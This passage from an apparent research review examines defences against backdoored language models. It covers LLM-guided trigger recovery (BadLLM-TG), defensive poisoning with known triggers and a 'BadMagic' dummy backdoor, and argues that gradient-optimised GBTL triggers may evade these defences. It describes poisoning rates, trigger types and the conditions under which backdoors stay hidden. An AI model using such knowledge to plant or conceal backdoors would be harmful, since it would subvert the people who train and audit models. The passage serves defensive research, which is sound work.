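Here $D^{*}$ is the poisoned dataset, $\mathcal{M}$ with weights $\hat{\theta}$ is the poisoned model, and $\hat{y}$ is the suspected target label. The generator $\mathcal{G}$, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrites the text $x$ according to a prompt $p$. GBTL's objective has the same form, except that it searches for a token and runs on the unpoisoned model.

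BadLLM-TG does not use gradients to choose words. It works in three stages:

1. **Finding the target label.** The defender trains a model on the suspect data and picks out the 5% of examples on which its confidence varies most early in training. Models tend to learn poisoned samples unusually fast, so the most common label in this group is probably the target.
2. **Guessing the trigger.** The large language model reads examples with that label and proposes a pattern. It inserts the pattern into examples with other labels, receives the poisoned model's loss as feedback, and revises its proposal.
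3. **Removing the backdoor.** The defender inserts the recovered trigger throughout the training set, keeps the original labels and retrains the model on both versions.

In a published example, the generator identified abbreviations such as "cf" in the target-class reviews. It then inserted "cf" into a clean review, and the poisoned model's prediction flipped. The whole exchange used 3,607 tokens.

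Across three datasets and four triggers, the average ASR fell from 93.29% to 14.29%, a drop of 79 points, although the abstract gives 76.2%. Average clean accuracy fell from 91.86% to 88.62%, but it fell by 20 points on SST-2 when the trigger was a sentence structure. The best of the four rival defences left an average ASR of 27.98%.

Zhang and colleagues did not test optimised triggers, and their conditions favoured the defender. They poisoned 20% of the training data, and between 10% and 40% in a further test, whereas GBTL poisons 1%. At that rate, 4,000 examples would include 40 poisoned ones, so the group of 200 that reveals the target label would contain at least 160 clean ones. The generator would also have to detect that an ordinary word such as "options" ends a few dozen reviews, which is much harder than detecting "cf" in a fifth of the data.

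A gradient-guided search on the poisoned model could be better suited to finding GBTL's triggers. These are usually one token long, so a defender who knows the target output could even test all 32,000 entries in Llama 2's vocabulary. A three-token trigger has about 33 trillion possibilities, too many to test without a guided search. The attacker's search may also make the trigger easier to find, because it selects a token that a clean model's gradients already point to, and poisoning should strengthen that token's effect. A clean model's gradients do not point to the trigger "cf", although a poisoned model's might.

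Finding a trigger does not prove that somebody planted it. Wallace and colleagues found short strings that misled classifiers nobody had poisoned. To find out whether a model has a backdoor, a defender therefore needs to run the same search on a clean model for comparison. This step is unnecessary if the defender only wants to repair the model, since retraining it on correctly labelled examples of a natural weakness does no harm.

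How precisely a backdoor responds to its trigger also affects the search for that trigger. BadLLM-TG worked better against a fixed sentence than against a rare word on all three datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that part of a sentence can activate a backdoor, so an imperfect guess still provides a useful signal. By this reasoning, GBTL's low false trigger rates would make its backdoor harder to find by gradual guessing.

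### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Two recent methods try to remove a backdoor without searching for its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then removes that one, hoping this will also remove the attacker's.

Kim and Lee call their version defensive poisoning. During training, the defender adds four triggers, such as "mn" and "bb", each to 1% of the data and each paired with a string of random words. A second round of training uses 128 clean examples and copies of them with the defensive triggers. Its loss is

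$$\mathcal{L}=\text{CE}(x,y)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d\mid x_d)}\right)$$

The first term is the usual loss on a clean instruction $x$ with the correct answer $y$. In the second, $x_d$ is the same instruction with a defensive trigger, $y_d$ is the random string, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The loss falls as the correct answer becomes more probable relative to the random string when the defensive trigger is present.

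The defence was tested on backdoors that made Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B answer rudely, with four triggers: "cf", a fixed sentence, a sentence structure, and the writing style of GPT-4o. The attack success rate was between 48.6% and 96.3% before the defence and at most 0.9% afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples left most of these backdoors working. The defence reduced Qwen3's general ability somewhat. The model then followed 76.6% to 81.2% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 78.0% to 84.9% after the attack alone and 90.4% when trained on clean data.

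Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, offer a reason why such a method could work. For each trigger $t$ and layer $\ell$ of the model, they measured the average change in activations that the trigger causes:

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(x\text{ with }t)-h_\ell(x)\big]$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation for the input $x$ and $D$ is a set of 50 examples. They compared backdoors that all made a model comply with harmful requests. From the middle layers onwards, two triggers of the same type, such as two made-up words, caused changes with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For a word and a writing style, or a word and a sentence structure, it was 0.6 to 0.8. The backdoors seem to share machinery for switching from refusal to compliance. Part of the similarity may come from the outputs being alike, as Iwahana and colleagues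 acknowledge.

In the defence proposed by Iwahana and colleagues, the defender plants a dummy backdoor by fine-tuning the suspect model on safe examples and 200 harmful requests that contain the trigger "BadMagic" and are paired with harmful answers. A second round of fine-tuning pairs the same trigger with refusals. The defender can also add the dummy backdoor during the original training. Iwahana and colleagues report a much lower attack success rate with little loss of general ability on three families of open models. The defender has to know what the attacker wanted, but not the trigger. Kim and Lee's defence does not require that knowledge, but the defender must control the original training to add the defensive triggers, so someone who downloads a finished model cannot use it.

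Both groups tested only hand-made triggers, including one long random string that no search had selected. Their results may not extend to optimised triggers, because the defence relies on mechanisms that poisoning creates and that the dummy and real backdoors share. A token chosen by GBTL already pushes an unpoisoned model towards the target output through associations learned in ordinary training. Removing a dummy backdoor might remove only the effect that poisoning added and leave the earlier effect in place.
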